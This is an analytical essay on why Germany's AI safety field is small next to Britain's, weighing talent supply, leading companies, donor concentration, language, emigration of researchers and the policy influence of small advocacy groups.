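A general shortage of AI experts does not explain why the field is so small. Germany had more than 17,000 AI researchers and engineers in September 2025, the fourth-highest number in the world, according to Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026). The total is roughly 117,000, or 1.4 per 1,000 inhabitants, if software and data specialists and people with basic AI skills are included. Britain has about 145,000 such professionals, according to a Euronews (2026) report on the same research, or 2.1 per 1,000. Relative to population, Britain thus has about 1.5 times as many AI professionals as Germany, a much smaller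 lead than it has in narrow AI safety.

A more common explanation is that Germany has no leading AI company. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces British concern about catastrophic risk to about 2012, when the progress of companies like DeepMind in London began to worry people. Leading companies also train staff who later found organizations or join the government. Alexander Zacherl, for example, went from DeepMind to Britain's institute.

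Some safety organizations are older than the companies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later based in Berkeley, dates from 2000 and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute from 2005, while DeepMind was founded in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015. The companies also do not employ very many safety researchers. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, though that could still be a few hundred people, far more than in Germany. A branch office does not seem to have the same effect as a headquarters. Three leading companies have offices in Zurich, but the local safety group has only recently been able to pay a director.

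Donors probably matter more. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), based in San Francisco, supplies most of the philanthropic money for AI safety, and only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on such grants. Since 2019, 120 safety papers at the main machine learning conferences have acknowledged Open Philanthropy, while no other philanthropic funder appears in more than ten. With so few grantmakers, applicants who meet them at events in London or Berkeley have an advantage over applicants in Kassel.

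Germany has rich foundations, but they mostly fund work other than AI safety and governance. In 2024 interface received €305,000 from the Mercator foundation and €100,000 from the Robert Bosch foundation. The only grant on its list solely for AI governance was €32,000 from the Carl Zeiss foundation. Distance makes American money harder to get, but some does reach Germany, such as the $1 million for Andriushchenko's group.

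The third proposed cause is language. Most writing about effective altruism is in English, and Elsey and Moss suggest that this helps explain why members in English-speaking countries tend to be older and to have joined earlier. But a country does not need English as its first language to have a large community. The Netherlands, with only 18 million people, had 5.8 percent of survey respondents. Relative to population, that is almost four times Germany's share and well above Britain's. Fluency may still matter, since the Dutch speak excellent English.

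The Dutch figure also casts some doubt on the explanation that the field is small because the region lacks a leading developer of large AI models, since the Netherlands has none either. But that figure covers effective altruism as a whole, and a large EA community does not necessarily create jobs in AI safety.

Public-sector pay is the weakest of the usual explanations for why the field has been so small. Associations and think tanks can largely set their own salaries if they have the money, and the state had no AI security institute to recruit for until DE-AISI was created in 2026. Public-sector pay may well make it harder for DE-AISI to hire now.

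### Researchers who left

Several German researchers hold, or have held, leading positions in AI safety abroad:

| Researcher | Education | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Freiburg, then a doctorate in Canberra | DeepMind in London; co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team; joined Anthropic in 2024 to lead alignment research |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Doctorate in Tübingen | Co-founded Apollo Research in London in 2023 |
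| Sören Mindermann | Doctorate in Oxford | Worked with Yoshua Bengio in Montreal; scientific lead of the International AI Safety Report |
| Jan Kirchner | Doctorate at a Max Planck institute in Frankfurt | OpenAI, then Anthropic |

Hobbhahn and Kirchner completed their doctorates in Germany, so a good research post there might have kept them. Leike and Mindermann went abroad for theirs, so a German safety institute that hired only experienced researchers would have come too late for them. Keeping people like Leike would have required a German professor who supervised doctorates on AI safety, and Tübingen now has one.

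Four famous emigrants are little evidence of how common emigration is, because a table of them leaves out people who stayed and did something else. Fellowship numbers give a better idea of the scale. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people were expected to finish AI safety research fellowships worldwide in 2026. If 7 percent of them were German, the same share as in the EA survey, that would be 140 to 175 people in one year. Germany's narrow field could not employ nearly that many, so most of those who wanted to stay in AI safety would have to leave or work remotely.

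In the EA survey, 62 percent of respondents in Switzerland came from another country, most often Germany. Zurich's community may therefore have grown partly by drawing people away from German cities.

Some researchers have also moved or returned to Germany. Geiping earned a doctorate in Siegen, worked at the University of Maryland and then came to Tübingen. Andriushchenko returned to Tübingen after a doctorate in Lausanne, and Abdelnabi, who is Egyptian, has spent much of her research career in Germany. Of the 150 new AI professors, 54 came from abroad.

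Among AI workers in general, Interface found that more now move from the United States to Europe than the other way, for the first time in years, so the old picture of a brain drain is out of date. Of the AI workers in Germany, 49.8 percent took their first degree there, up from 46 percent a year earlier. This share covers only people who work in Germany, so it does not measure how many German graduates left.

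Science|Business' *Germany, Netherlands and Italy gain AI researchers, France loses out* (2026) reports that the number of AI researchers and engineers rose by 65 percent in Germany in 2025 and fell by 45 percent in France. The data come from public professional profiles and may exaggerate changes. It is hard to believe that almost half of France's AI researchers left or changed jobs within a year. Some of the change may come from people describing their work differently, or from the data company classifying them differently.

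Emigration is probably more a result of the field's small size than its original cause. People leave because the jobs are elsewhere, and then fewer people remain to supervise beginners or found organizations, which makes it harder to create jobs at home. London and the Bay Area's early start and funding explain more of the difference in size than emigration does.

### Can a small group in a large country matter?

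A German group might have more influence per person than a British one, because Germany has a vote on EU law and Britain does not. The EU can require a company to give the AI Office access to a model. Britain's institute has no such power, and its size has not made up for this. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that the institute had not been offered access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Dacombe (2026) argues in *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power* that the institute's earlier access depended on the goodwill of American companies and, officials suspect, of the American government.

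Specialists in Berlin also face less competition for officials' attention. A London ministry that wants advice on dangerous AI models can call dozens of specialists, so one more makes little difference. A German official may know only two or three, so the work of one of them could easily end up in a ministerial briefing.

Germany's weight in the EU makes it more valuable to persuade the German government, but doesn't make success more likely. Large industry associations such as Bitkom also lobby the government, and a group of three people may be too small to follow technical research, answer consultations and maintain contacts in several ministries at once.

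Comparing Germany with similar countries could provide better evidence. Italy also opposed binding rules for foundation models in 2023, and in early 2025 it was also outside the network of AI security institutes. If Italy, without a group like KIRA, adopted much the same policies at much the same time, German advocates probably changed little. If Germany acted earlier or chose a design that only its own advocates had proposed, the case that they influenced policy would be stronger.

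Since June 2024, German ministries have had to state in the explanation of a draft law whether lobbyists contributed substantially to its content. A draft law giving DE-AISI its own legal form would have to include such a statement. If the statement named KIRA, that would be much better evidence of KIRA's influence than the size of its staff.
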